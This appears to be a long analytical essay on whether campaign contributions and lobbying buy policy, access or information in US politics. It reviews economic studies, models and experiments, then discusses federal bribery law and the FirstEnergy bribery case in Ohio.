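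Evidence about staff who later become lobbyists is just as hard to interpret. *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional staff, found that members who employ them get more legislative work done, especially in the staff members' final terms, and give lobbying firms more access. These staff may be doing favours for future employers, which would fit the exchange theory, or working harder to show skills that any employer would want, or both.

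Trust is the more convincing explanation of why an official who wants accurate advice would prefer a connected lobbyist, but it doesn't rule out favours. If officials believe only people they know, they may ignore a group that has accurate information but no connected lobbyist, while a richer group can hire someone they already trust. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, writes that former legislators who lobby get favourable outcomes more often than other lobbyists and so add to the advantages of groups with money.

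To separate trust from favours, a researcher would need to know whether connected lobbyists give better information or whether their clients win even when their case is weak. The studies of lobbyists' careers have no data on what lobbyists told officials. A field experiment on donors' meetings and research on corporate charity, both part of a separate line of work on access, give more direct evidence of what money buys.

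### Bills that barely pass

The exchange theory makes its sharpest prediction about close votes. Suppose that 214 of the 435 House members support a bill that needs 218 votes to pass. An interest group that wants the bill has a strong reason to buy four more votes, because three would achieve nothing, and no reason to buy a fifth. If groups often do this, they will turn many narrow defeats into narrow wins, so unusually few results should fall just below the pass mark and unusually many just above it. Contributions should also be larger around the bills that passed narrowly.

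In *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019) looked for both patterns in 12,404 House votes from 1990 to 2014. Results just above the passing threshold were 1.85 times as common as results just below it. At those rates, about 285 votes would fall within the first percentage point above the threshold and about 154 within the last point below it. The imbalance came mainly from election years, when narrow passages were 3.1 times as common as narrow defeats. In other years the ratio was only 1.2, which could easily be due to chance.

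Many narrow victories could also arise without any outside money. Party leaders count votes in advance and can postpone a bill they expect to lose by a few votes. Members can also trade votes, so that one supports a farm bill in return for another's support on a highway bill. Matter and colleagues present evidence that postponement doesn't explain their results, but the case for vote-buying depends mostly on the evidence about contributions.

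They added up the contributions representatives received each day from four weeks before a vote to four weeks after it. Representatives received more money around bills that narrowly passed than around bills that narrowly failed. The difference appeared even in the days before the vote and came mainly from contributions to members who voted yes. Small gifts from individuals, which are more likely to express support than to buy anything, showed no such difference. The excess of narrow victories also occurred mainly on subjects that interest groups care about, and its link with contributions tended to grow stronger after the *Citizens United* decision.

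These details make the vote-buying explanation more plausible than the cluster of narrow victories alone would. Matter and colleagues argue that donors can't simply have been reacting to the result, because the money arrived before the vote. But lobbyists count votes too, and a group that expects a bill to pass may send money to reliable supporters shortly beforehand. The economists could match contributions to bills only by date, so they couldn't tell what any particular contribution was for. If party leaders tend to schedule their hardest winnable votes in weeks when members are raising a lot of money, narrow victories and high contributions could coincide without either causing the other.

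Even if vote-buying explains the whole pattern, it directly concerns only close votes, which are a small part of what Congress does. In most of the years studied, fewer than 10 percent of House votes ended with between 48 and 52 percent in favour. The excess of narrow victories also implies that groups more often paid to pass bills than to defeat them. A group that wants to stop a bill has usually had plenty of chances before the final vote, which may explain this imbalance even though much lobbying aims to prevent change.

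### Objections from firms that spent nothing

The exchange theory faces a bigger problem if groups can change policy without paying. Tariff suspensions provide a good test. For example, an American paint maker that pays a tariff on an imported pigment can ask a member of Congress to sponsor a bill suspending that tariff for two or three years. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, then asks American producers of similar products whether they object. Answering costs them very little. Congressional committees decide which of these small bills to include in one large bill, which passes by unanimous consent.

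Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied more than 1,400 of these bills, introduced between 1999 and 2006. Producers objected to about one in six, and in about two-thirds of those cases the objecting firms had spent nothing on politics. Bills opposed by such firms were still much less likely to succeed than unopposed ones, and even less likely if two or more firms objected.

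In Grossman and Helpman's model, by contrast, an industry that pays nothing gets little or even negative protection. Ludema and colleagues explain their result with a model based on persuasion. Legislators learn from an objection that the suspension would hurt a firm enough for it to answer the survey. If the firm also pays for lobbying, they can infer that the suspension would hurt it more. The data fit this account. Spending by the importer made a suspension more likely and spending by opponents made it less likely, but an extra objecting firm had a larger effect than spending by either side.

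The rules alone might explain why objections work, but they didn't make a single objection an automatic veto. One of the committees had a stated policy of accepting only bills that raised no objection, and unanimous consent gives every legislator a veto. Yet about a fifth of the bills that firms opposed still succeeded, and the number of objecting firms made a difference.

It is harder to know what legislators learned from the objections. A member who hears that a suspension would hurt a local factory may conclude that it is bad for the economy, or that supporting it would lose votes. Ludema and colleagues count only money, not votes, as a quid pro quo. Their evidence is therefore strong against the view that only money moves policy, but weaker against a broader exchange theory in which groups also offer votes. Unpaid messages are also unusually likely to have an effect on tariff suspensions,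 because officials ask for the messages and each bill affects only a few firms. A firm that wrote to Congress uninvited about a major tax bill might get no reply.

The size of the effect also depends on the model economists use to interpret it. In a 2011 draft, Ludema and colleagues concluded that objections outweighed the importer's spending because the government was biased towards domestic producers. By 2013 they attributed about three-quarters of the difference to the information in the objections, and the rest to the difficulty of getting every legislator to agree.

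### What survives, and why totals can't decide it

The evidence strongly supports the claim that connections are valuable to clients. The best evidence is that lobbying revenue falls when a senator leaves office and rises when a firm's lobbyist joins the government. The evidence does not support lobbyists' own claim that they earn their fees mainly through expertise, at least across the industry as a whole. But lobbying can still supply information even if the lobbyist isn't the expert, and the tariff objections show that information can affect policy even when no money accompanies it. Bertrand and colleagues likewise reject the view that lobbyists offer only expertise or only connections.

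A weaker form of the exchange theory is still plausible. The tariff study contradicts the version in which only payment changes policy, but the pattern of close votes gives some reason to think that contributions sometimes buy the last few votes a bill needs. These studies tested the subsidy theory least directly, because none of them measured how much work allies did with a lobbyist's help. The clean air dispute remains better evidence for that theory than any figure on lobbying revenue.

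Many researchers have tried to separate the theories by type of spending, treating an effect of campaign contributions as evidence of exchange and an effect of lobbying expenditure as evidence of information. But Ludema and colleagues point out that a contribution, like any costly signal, can also convey information. And lobbying money can reach politicians indirectly, through help with fundraising or the promise of a job.

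Showing that groups that spend more are more successful doesn't tell us which theory is right either. Ludema and colleagues extended their model so that politicians valued the spending itself, as they do in the exchange theory, and its predictions were similar. All three theories predict that the manufacturer's $2 million would make its phase-in amendment more likely to pass, so a larger or more accurate spending total wouldn't distinguish between them.

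The more informative studies used events that changed one factor at a time. When a senator retires, a lobbyist loses that relationship but keeps the same skills. A politician's move to another committee changes the issues he handles without changing the lobbyist's connections, and an objection made without a payment still conveys information. A comparable test for the manufacturer would be whether the committee accepted equally good cost figures from a firm with no lobbyist and no PAC.

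## Money that buys a hearing or an informant, 1995 to 2025

A firm with no lobbyist and no PAC may have excellent cost figures and never get to show them to a committee. Many people who have given or received campaign money say it buys that chance. Cotton (2007), in *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access*, quotes former congressman Thomas Downey as saying that money buys access but not a position. In a survey of interest groups published in 1982, every business representative mentioned access as a reason for contributing.

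If these accounts are right, the exchange and persuasion theories each describe part of what happens, because the group pays, but only for an opportunity to persuade. The public may gain or lose, depending on whether the groups that pay are also the ones with something useful to say.

In 1995, David Austen-Smith modelled how contributions buy a hearing. As Cotton describes the model, officials can't check what groups tell them, so they believe a group only if it has contributed enough, which makes the contribution a costly signal. Cotton objects that officials would learn nothing from the meeting itself, because every group would make the same claim. The model also predicts that groups give most to officials who disagree with them, but groups tend to give to officials who share their views. Austen-Smith could avoid this second problem by assuming that officials don't know what each group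 wants, but Cotton finds that assumption unreasonable. Cotton's own model assumes that groups have evidence that officials can check only by meeting them.

### Bidding for half an hour

Suppose a manufacturer wants a ten-year phase-in of new safety tests and a consumer group wants no phase-in. Each has evidence whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, and each knows only the strength of its own. The best phase-in for the public is 5 years, plus the strength of the manufacturer's evidence, minus the strength of the consumer group's. Each year is worth 20 to either side.

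The legislator has time for one meeting and gives it to whichever group contributes more. She keeps both contributions, then chooses the phase-in she thinks is best for the public. In Cotton's equilibrium, a group with evidence of strength *s* contributes 20*s* − 2*s*². The contribution is 18 for a strength of 1, 32 for 2, 42 for 3, 48 for 4 and 50 for 5.

Stronger evidence always means a larger contribution, so the legislator can work out the strength of evidence she hasn't heard. If the manufacturer gives 48 and the consumer group gives 18, she meets the manufacturer, confirms that its evidence has a strength of 4, and infers that the consumer group's has a strength of 1. She correctly chooses 8 years.

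A manufacturer with evidence of strength 2 could give 48 instead of 32 to make its case look stronger. But it would have an 80 percent chance of outbidding the consumer group and having to show the legislator its real evidence. The bluff would work only in the other 20 percent of cases, adding two years worth a total of 40, so the manufacturer would pay an extra 16 for an average gain of 8. If the legislator met nobody, she could never expose a bluff, so she would learn nothing from contributions and groups would stop making them.

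The legislator collects a combined average of about 67 from the two groups and always makes the right decision. On these assumptions, limiting contributions does harm. With a cap of 25 or less, every group would give the full amount allowed, however weak its evidence. The legislator would have to guess that the group she didn't meet had evidence of average strength, and her decisions would be off by an average of 1.25 years.

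### Groups that can't pay

This result requires both groups to have money. A legislator who knows that one group is poorer can often allow for it, since 30 from a poor group suggests stronger evidence than 30 from a rich one. She can't do this for a group that has nothing to give. If the consumer group has no money, she always meets the manufacturer and assumes that the consumer group's evidence has a strength of 2.5. Suppose it is really 5 and the manufacturer's is 3. The best phase-in is then 3 years, but she chooses 5.5. Her guess is right on average, so a group with no money gains when its evidence is weaker than she assumes and loses when it is stronger, with the largest losses when its evidence is strongest.

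Cotton also considers a legislator who doesn't know which groups are rich. Rich groups with strong evidence can then outbid poor ones with equally strong evidence, and policy tends to favour the rich. A cap can remove this advantage, but Cotton shows that it often leaves citizens worse off, because the legislator learns less from the contributions. In a version of the model much like the phase-in example, a cap low enough for every group to afford helps citizens only if the poor groups' budget falls within a range about 0.2 wide, when the largest contribution is 50.

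Officials might charge a fixed price for access instead of holding an auction. Cotton (2015), in *Competing for Attention*, notes that a fixed price doesn't fully inform the official, because every group that pays gives the same amount. The payment reveals only that a group's evidence was worth the fee. Cotton (2008), in *Access Fees in Politics*, finds that politicians set the fee too high to raise more money. A cap on contributions can then help by making access cheaper, although banning them altogether is never best.

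*Pay-to-play politics* (Cotton 2012) finds, in another model, that the politician always offers access to the rich group but only sometimes to the poorer one. This doesn't make the rich group better off. When it alone has access, the fee uses up everything it expected to gain, and the group without access ends up ahead. But this result depends on the politician correctly allowing for the evidence she hasn't heard. A busy politician who took the only case she heard at face value would favour whoever had paid.

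A politician may also prefer to sell the decision itself. In the phase-in example, each side would pay up to 200 to get its own extreme policy instead of its opponent's. That is three times what the legislator can collect by selling access, but the resulting policy would be wrong by an average of five years. She will sell just access if avoiding that error is worth more to her than the 133 she gives up. Cotton expects politicians to sell favours mainly on issues their constituents care little about, and a cap can help there by making favours less profitable. If so, the same legislator could sell hearings on one bill and votes on another, and evidence for one theory wouldn't count against the other.

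The auction model is hard to reconcile with what PACs give. When a policy is worth millions to an industry, the legal limit on contributions is very low by comparison, so the model predicts that nearly all groups will give the maximum. Most PACs give far less. Such small contributions may help a group get a meeting, but an official can't learn much from them about whose evidence is best.

### When a study makes favours more expensive

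In Morten Bennedsen and Sven Feldmann's 2006 model, groups can use both information and contributions to influence policy. Cotton explains that the groups still buy policy, but what the official learns changes the price. Bennedsen and Feldmann found that searching for information can therefore make it more expensive to influence policy through contributions.

Suppose a phase-in is equally likely to benefit the public by 20 or to harm it by 120. The official expects an average harm of 50, so she will grant the phase-in for a contribution of 50. If the manufacturer commissions a study and the result is good, she will grant the phase-in for nothing. If the result is bad, or if she knows about the study and the manufacturer won't show it to her, she will want 120. With the study, the manufacturer therefore pays an average contribution of 60 instead of 50, plus the cost of the study.

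A manufacturer that values the phase-in at 200 would buy it whatever the study found, so it does better to skip the study and pay the 50. One that values it at 55 gains only 5 by paying without a study. A study would give it an even chance of getting the phase-in free, which is worth 27.5 on average before the cost of the research. This fits Bennedsen and Feldmann's finding that the most extreme groups may rely entirely on contributions instead of information. They also found that competition between groups can reduce the search for information, contrary to the usual view that rivals keep officials well informed.

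### Identical requests to 191 offices

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether contributions buy access. Groups give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if money made no difference. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) avoided this problem with the first randomized field experiment on the subject.

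The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organization with about 3.5 million members, which was campaigning in the summer of 2013 for a bill to ban a chemical. The organization approached 191 representatives from one party who had not cosponsored the bill. In each district, it first found around a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

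Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three, matched on traits such as ideology, environmental voting record and years in Congress, and picked one office from each set at random. That office received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors", while the other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. All the visitors were donors. The emails didn't include their names or how much they had given, or suggest that they had given to the legislator being contacted. Staff at CREDO Action followed a script in all later messages so that they wouldn't treat the two groups of offices differently.

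| Who agreed to a meeting | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Kalla and Broockman conclude that senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected to meet donors. Differences as large as those in the second and third rows would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07), and the small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The word "donors" mainly changed whom the visitors met and had little clear effect on whether they got a meeting.

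The numbers behind these percentages are small. Senior officials agreed to meet in 12 of the 64 "donor" offices and 7 of the other 127, so the true advantage could be quite a bit smaller or larger than threefold. Earlier research had often found no advantage. In an experiment with congressional staff that Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva published in 2000, requests from PACs got no preference over requests from constituents. But the visitors in 2013 were ordinary people, and Kalla and Broockman argue in a summary of the research that major donors must get a hearing much more easily.

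The experiment shows almost nothing about votes. Congress never voted on the chemical bill. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several offices that never answered the emails cosponsored it anyway. With so few cosponsors, Kalla and Broockman could not have detected a modest effect of the meetings.

The experiment also doesn't show why the offices preferred donors. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may hope for a contribution or want to keep one from going to an opponent, which would fit the exchange theory. Legislators may also take a history of donating as a sign of shared views or expertise, which would fit the informational theory. Or the offices may have thought that an organization cared more about the bill if it mentioned donors.

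These results only partly support Cotton's model. Donations did improve access, as the model assumes. But the visitors had donated before anyone asked them to discuss the chemical, and the offices didn't know the amounts. Staff therefore couldn't judge the quality of the visitors' evidence from the word "donors", yet they still gave those visitors meetings with more senior people. In *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, Awad and Minaudier (2025) observe that the monetary value of access is still poorly understood, which makes it unclear what researchers can infer from a group's spending.

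### Lobbyists who turn clients away

Officials can also ration their time by relying on lobbyists to screen requests. In *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, Hirsch, Kang and colleagues assume that politicians are short of time more than expertise. A lobbyist can check clients' requests and bring a politician only those that would suit her. If she trusts the lobbyist's judgement, she will sometimes grant these requests without looking into them, and clients will pay for that advantage.

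A politician's trust in a lobbyist makes cheating profitable. Suppose a favour is worth 100 to a client. If the politician grants everything the lobbyist brings her, a client with a bad request will pay up to 100 for the lobbyist's help, and a lobbyist who cares only about money will accept. The politician, expecting this, will stop trusting the lobbyist, who then has nothing to sell. A lobbyist who shares the politician's aims, or is a close friend, may dislike misleading her enough to refuse. The politician can then keep trusting the lobbyist, so caring about something besides money can make the lobbyist richer.

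Hirsch and colleagues tested this with reports from lobbyists for foreign governments and other foreign interests. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, these lobbyists, unlike domestic ones, must disclose which politicians they contact. From 2007 to 2010, they were more likely to contact politicians ideologically closer to them, and earned higher fees for doing so. But when they did contact a politician, they did so on behalf of fewer clients if the politician was ideologically closer. If they were simply selling access to friendly politicians, they should have brought those politicians more clients.

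These results favour trust as an explanation of why clients pay so much for connections. They don't rule out favours, because a lobbyist who asks a friend for too many will wear out the friendship, and that would also limit how many clients the lobbyist takes on. Hirsch and colleagues counted the clients but couldn't observe whether the requests were any good. Foreign governments can't legally contribute to American campaigns, so their lobbyists may depend on credibility more than most.

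### Charities that repeat their donors' arguments

An official who distrusts a lobbyist can check whether someone with no stake in the matter agrees. When a federal agency proposes a rule, for example, it invites public comments. Its staff expect a company to object to a costly rule, but may take the objection more seriously if a charity makes it too.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined whether companies and nonprofits that agree with each other do so independently. They collected both groups' comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and looked for financial ties in the tax forms on which large companies' charitable foundations list their grants. These grants are legal and tax-exempt, but an official reading a comment would have trouble tracing them.

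Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the recipients weren't using similar words to argue the opposite. An agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to a company's comments when recent recipients of the company's grants had also commented. The economists conclude that companies use grants to get nonprofits to make favourable comments, and that these comments bring the agencies' discussion closer to the companies' views.

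This undermines one of the main protections against biased advice. Suppose a regulator thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to be good or bad. The company would object either way, so she learns nothing from its objection. She hears the same objection from a charity she believes is independent and right 80 percent of the time, and concludes that the rule is 80 percent likely to be bad. But if the company pays half of such charities and those charities always repeat its view, the correct figure is only 60 percent. Hearing from more charities won't help if the same company funds them all, because they would all object whether the rule was good or bad.

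A regulator who learns that this goes on but can't tell which charities are involved has to discount comments from all of them, so the independent ones lose influence they deserve. If she knew who funded each commenter, she could discount only the paid ones.

The grants look more innocent under the subsidy theory. A charity may have agreed with the company all along but lacked the staff to write a comment until the money arrived. Its comment would then be sincere, and Bertrand and colleagues would have found much the same patterns in timing and wording. Even so, the regulator would hear mostly from charities whose views suited someone with money, and would mistake their comments for a fair sample of opinion.

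The finding about final rules also needs some caution. Agencies explain how they dealt with important comments, so they may discuss a company's points in order to reject them. A rule that matters to many charities may also be one on which the company has a strong case. The similarity shows that the agencies paid attention to the company's arguments, but not that they changed the rules in response.

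Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is two and a half times annual PAC contributions and 35 percent of federal lobbying spending. Companies don't have to disclose this giving as political spending, and taxpayers subsidize it.

### Agencies that give way in advance

Industries can pressure an agency as well as inform it. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that proposes a rule and an industry that then works to weaken it. The industry might submit analyses, testify, complain to legislators or threaten to sue. In the model, both sides already know the relevant facts, so these efforts give the agency no new information and only weaken the rule and make the agency's work harder.

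Let 0 stand for no regulation, which is what the industry wants, and suppose the agency wants a rule of strength 10. The final strength is:

x = A − b / (2c)

A is the strength the agency wants, b is how much trouble each point of weakening causes the agency, and c is how expensive lobbying is for the industry. If b is 8 and c is 1, the agency proposes a rule of strength 12, knowing the industry will fight it. The industry's lobbying weakens the rule by 6 points, so the final rule has a strength of 6.

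If lobbying becomes 60 percent cheaper, so that c is 0.4, the final strength falls to 0. The agency foresees that any real rule would bring more trouble than it is worth, so it proposes nothing, and the industry doesn't need to lobby. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of agency capture. Measuring the industry's influence by its lobbying would miss this case, because the industry gets everything it wants without lobbying.

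An organization that could use AI to produce analyses and legal objections at almost no cost would make this threat especially strong. The problem would remain even if the analyses were correct, because agency staff would still have to read and answer them. Groll and O'Halloran also warn that agencies short of expertise or resources may in effect hand their rule-making authority to the industries they regulate.

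Congress sets a default rule and decides how far the agency may depart from it. The industry can influence Congress too, by offering contributions in return for a weaker default. If Congress wants a rule of strength 6 but gives policy three-quarters of the weight and contributions a quarter, it sets the default at 4.5.

A Congress that cared only about policy would want an agency tougher than itself, to offset the pressure the agency would face. To get a final strength of 6 in the first example, it would need an agency that wanted 10, or 16 once lobbying became 60 percent cheaper.

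## Where US law draws the line: quid pro quo and the FirstEnergy case

In Cotton's model, a legislator gives meetings to whichever group contributes most. If the money went to her campaign, she would probably not be guilty of bribery under US federal law, because prosecutors have to prove a quid pro quo, which the Supreme Court has defined narrowly since 1991. Much of what the exchange theory describes is therefore legal.

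### What prosecutors have to prove

In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a state legislator who had taken campaign contributions from a lobbyist for a group of doctors, discussed a bill with the lobbyist and later sponsored it. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict if the legislator knew the contributions came with an expectation of influence. The justices reversed the conviction, holding that when the payment is a campaign contribution, prosecutors have to show that the official made an explicit promise or undertaking in return.

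An "explicit" bargain can be unspoken. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), the justices upheld the conviction of a county commissioner who took $8,000, supposedly as a campaign contribution, knowing that the giver wanted his vote. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the FirstEnergy case in 2026, quotes Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in *Evans*, where he wrote that requiring the two sides to state their bargain would let them defeat the law with "knowing winks and nods." Both sides must clearly understand the terms, but jurors can infer that understanding from the parties' words and actions. The crime is complete once the official takes the money in return for the promise, so an official who then cheats the buyer, the risk that makes illegal deals so hard to enforce, is as guilty as one who delivers.

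The Court has also ruled that Congress can't limit campaign money merely because it gives donors influence. In *Citizens United* (2010), the majority wrote that ingratiation and access "are not corruption". Chief Justice Roberts repeated this in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), which struck down limits on the total that one donor could give to all candidates and parties. He added that Congress may not target officials' "general gratitude" to donors, since voters expect the people they elect to respond to their supporters.

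The justices went further in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), decided six to three on June 30, striking down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates. The Court had upheld those limits in 2001, partly because they curbed donors' "undue influence" on officeholders. The new majority held that only quid pro quo corruption, or the appearance of it, can justify such limits. A donor's hope that a party will pass the money to a particular candidate isn't enough, it held. The majority thought other safeguards were adequate, including donor disclosure rules for parties and candidates.

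The law also defines an official act more narrowly than one might expect. The Supreme Court case *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned Robert McDonnell, a governor of Virginia who, with his wife, accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from the businessman Jonnie Williams. The gifts included a Rolex and $20,000 of designer clothes. Williams wanted the state's universities to study his company's nutritional supplement. The governor introduced him to the state's health secretary, and prosecutors said that he also hosted events for the company and contacted other officials about the studies. Little came of these efforts, and one official's aide sent Williams what she called a "polite blow-off" email.

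A jury convicted McDonnell, but the justices unanimously threw out the verdict because the trial judge had defined "official act" too broadly. They held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, such as whether a university will start a study. Setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not enough by itself, but pressing another official to make such a decision counts, and so does agreeing to do so. Under this definition, the meetings with senior officials that donors obtained in Kalla and Broockman's experiment would be legal even if a donor had openly paid for one with a contribution.

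The timing of a payment also matters. While James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, the city bought $1.1 million worth of trash trucks from a local company. The company wrote him a $13,000 cheque the following year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Snyder v. United States* (2024). In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal bribery statute for state and local officials covers bribes but not gratuities, or rewards for something the official has already done. The majority reasoned that state and local governments already regulate gifts to their 19 million officials, according to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of anti-bribery law*. A separate statute still bars federal officials from taking such rewards.

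The manufacturer that wants a five-year phase-in of new safety tests shows how these rulings compare with the exchange theory:

| What the manufacturer does | Federal bribery? | Does the exchange theory fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a member's campaign $5,000 because she already supports a phase-in | No | No |
| Gives $5,000 hoping that she will be grateful and offer its amendment | No, unless they have an agreement | Yes |
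| Gives $5,000 in return for a meeting | No, because a meeting is not an official act | Partly, since the money buys access |
| Pays a mayor $5,000 after his city has bought its products, with no earlier agreement | No, though state or local rules may forbid it | Yes, if he expected a reward |
| Gives $5,000 in return for a promise to offer the amendment | Yes, even if she never offers it | Yes |

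The justices drew these lines to protect political speech and ordinary contact between officials and the public. In *McDonnell* they worried that officials would stop helping constituents for fear of prosecution. That is a good reason to limit prosecutions, but it has little to do with whether the conduct serves anyone except the donor. A company may therefore break no law and still get policy in return for money.

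Some real bargains would also be almost impossible to prove. The students in Großer and colleagues' experiment reached lasting deals even though they couldn't talk to each other. A prosecutor's only evidence would have been a list of transfers and tax rates.

### A company that needed a bailout and a politician who needed money

The FirstEnergy case is unusually well documented because of the participants' conversations, texts and later testimony. The federal appeals court ruling *United States v. Householder* (6th Cir. 2025) describes what happened. In 2016 FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility company, owned a subsidiary with two failing nuclear plants and wanted a guaranteed payment to support them. When it could not get one from the federal government, it turned to Ohio, where the leaders of the state House did not support the company.

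Larry Householder had been Speaker of the Ohio House in the early 2000s and wanted the job back. He planned to recruit candidates for the 2018 election who would vote for him as Speaker, and he needed someone to pay for their campaigns. At a dinner in Washington in January 2017, a FirstEnergy vice president told Householder's strategist, Jeffrey Longstreth, to set up a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit that can accept unlimited sums without naming its donors. Longstreth named the group Generation Now.

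| When | FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1 million, in four instalments | Householder's campaign to become Speaker |
| 2018 | About $1.9 million | The election of candidates loyal to him |
| Spring 2019 | About $15 million | The passage of House Bill 6, the bailout |
| August to October 2019 | About $38 million | The defeat of a referendum to repeal it |
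| Later | $2 million | A ballot measure to let him stay Speaker for longer |

Nearly all of Householder's candidates won their primaries, and those who reached the House made him Speaker in January 2019. He set up an energy subcommittee and put many of them on it. House Bill 6 became law that July and gave FirstEnergy a bailout worth $1.3 billion. Opponents then had 90 days to collect about 265,000 signatures for a referendum. Householder and his allies pressed the state attorney general to reject the petition, and the resulting delay left opponents only 54 days, in which they didn't get enough signatures.

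About 95 percent of the money arrived after Householder became Speaker, much of it after the bill had passed. Neither side could have sued the other for breaking the deal, but each always had a reason to keep it, because the company needed him to defend the law and he needed its money to stay in power.

FirstEnergy got about $22 of bailout for each dollar it paid, while farm groups seem to get $6,000 in subsidies for each dollar of PAC money. Its $60 million therefore looks much more like a real price. The case suggests that disclosed contributions may seem too small to buy policy partly because serious buyers pay in other ways. But this is one case, and most of the money went to advertising and the referendum fight. FirstEnergy might have had to pay for much of that even if Householder had been honest.

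### What outsiders could see

Very little of this appeared in public records. Ohio limits contributions to candidates' campaigns and requires their disclosure, and a FirstEnergy lobbyist made some to Householder's candidates. Neither rule applied to the payments to Generation Now. Canary Media's *Ohio utility corruption defendants to SCOTUS* adds that Householder hadn't announced any plan to push through a bailout. An observer in early 2019 could have seen a struggling company lobbying for help, modest contributions, and a Speaker who had long supported utilities. A researcher comparing the disclosed contributions with the $1.3 billion would have found another case in which policy looked suspiciously cheap.

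Investigators learned of the scheme through a failed bribe. Matthew Borges, a FirstEnergy lobbyist, wanted to know how many signatures the referendum campaign had collected, so he offered to pay off the debts of Tyler Fehrman, who worked for the signature-gathering firm. Fehrman refused and went to the FBI, which had him record his later conversations with Borges. Borges described an "unholy alliance" between Householder and FirstEnergy. If Borges had not approached Fehrman, the FBI would have needed another insider to learn about the arrangement, because the public filings would not have revealed it.

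### Convictions, a settlement and appeals

A federal grand jury indicted Householder, Borges, Longstreth and two other lobbyists in 2020, along with Generation Now. Longstreth and Juan Cespedes, a lobbyist for the nuclear subsidiary, pleaded guilty and testified. In March 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Borges of racketeering conspiracy for agreeing to take part in a pattern of crimes that included bribery. The judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five.

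FirstEnergy settled with federal prosecutors in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the company also admitted the payments were bribes.

Householder argued on appeal that FirstEnergy's payments were campaign contributions, which *Citizens United* and *McCutcheon* protected. The Brennan Center and two other groups replied that free speech has never covered an exchange of money for official action. Householder had also spent some of the money on himself, including about $300,000 to settle a lawsuit and pay related legal costs.

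The Sixth Circuit upheld both convictions in May 2025. It agreed with Householder on one point, that the trial judge should have told jurors that bribery under Ohio law also required a quid pro quo. But the judges were sure the jury would have convicted him anyway, because the evidence of a quid pro quo was so strong. In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (Associated Press 2026). The refusal left the convictions in place but did not decide whether the lower courts were right about the law.

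The same month, the Supreme Court set aside the judgment in another case on which the Sixth Circuit had relied, for unrelated reasons. A jury had convicted P.G. Sittenfeld, a former Cincinnati councilman, of bribery and attempted extortion in 2022. President Trump later pardoned him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pardoned Ex-Cincinnati Councilman Gets Supreme Court Break* (2026), and prosecutors asked to drop the charges. The Court's brief order in *Sittenfeld v. United States* (2026) was based on that request and didn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

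Some disputes over the policy continued after the people involved were punished. In July 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court upheld a utility commission decision allowing a coal plant fee stemming from the House Bill 6 affair, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court upholds utility commission decision allowing coal plant bailout fee* (2026). The groups that challenged the decision said it had let utilities overcharge customers by about $115 million.

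### An ally with a price

Householder's lawyers told the jury that he had long believed in supporting Ohio's power plants. Cespedes also thought he was "very, very good on our issue" before the 2018 election. Anyone testing the subsidy theory would have classed him as an ally, and much of what FirstEnergy gave him was the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe. Its lobbyists explained the company's problems to him in detail, and its executives rewrote the draft bill about a dozen times. Borges suggested language for the bill and identified legislators who needed persuading.

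That expertise was real, and it came with a bribe. A company that has paid for a complicated bill still needs someone to write it. The FirstEnergy executives and Householder's office exchanged paper copies by courier to avoid leaving a record, but any company with a stake in a bill could have suggested the same edits. A legislature therefore can't conclude from a company's good drafts and accurate testimony that the company isn't also paying someone.

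It is harder to say how much the money changed. The trial judge told the jury it was no defence that an official would have done the same thing without the benefit, although the exchange and subsidy theories differ on that very question. Judge Amul Thapar criticized the instruction in a separate opinion, while agreeing that Householder was guilty under current law. He imagined a candidate who has promised to oppose a dam and then accepts $10,000 from a rancher who says the money is for that promise. Thapar argued that both could go to prison under the jury's instructions, even if the candidate would have opposed the dam anyway. He suggested that judges could instead ask jurors whether the official would have acted without the contribution.

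FirstEnergy's money probably would have passed that test. When the bill ran into opposition, the nuclear subsidiary hired a media consultant to promote it. Longstreth told the company to fire the consultant and pay Generation Now instead if it expected Householder's "continued support". An ally who threatens to withdraw his support unless he is paid is selling it, even if he believes in the cause. The earlier payments helped Householder, who already favoured the company, become Speaker, so they may have changed Ohio's policy without changing his views.

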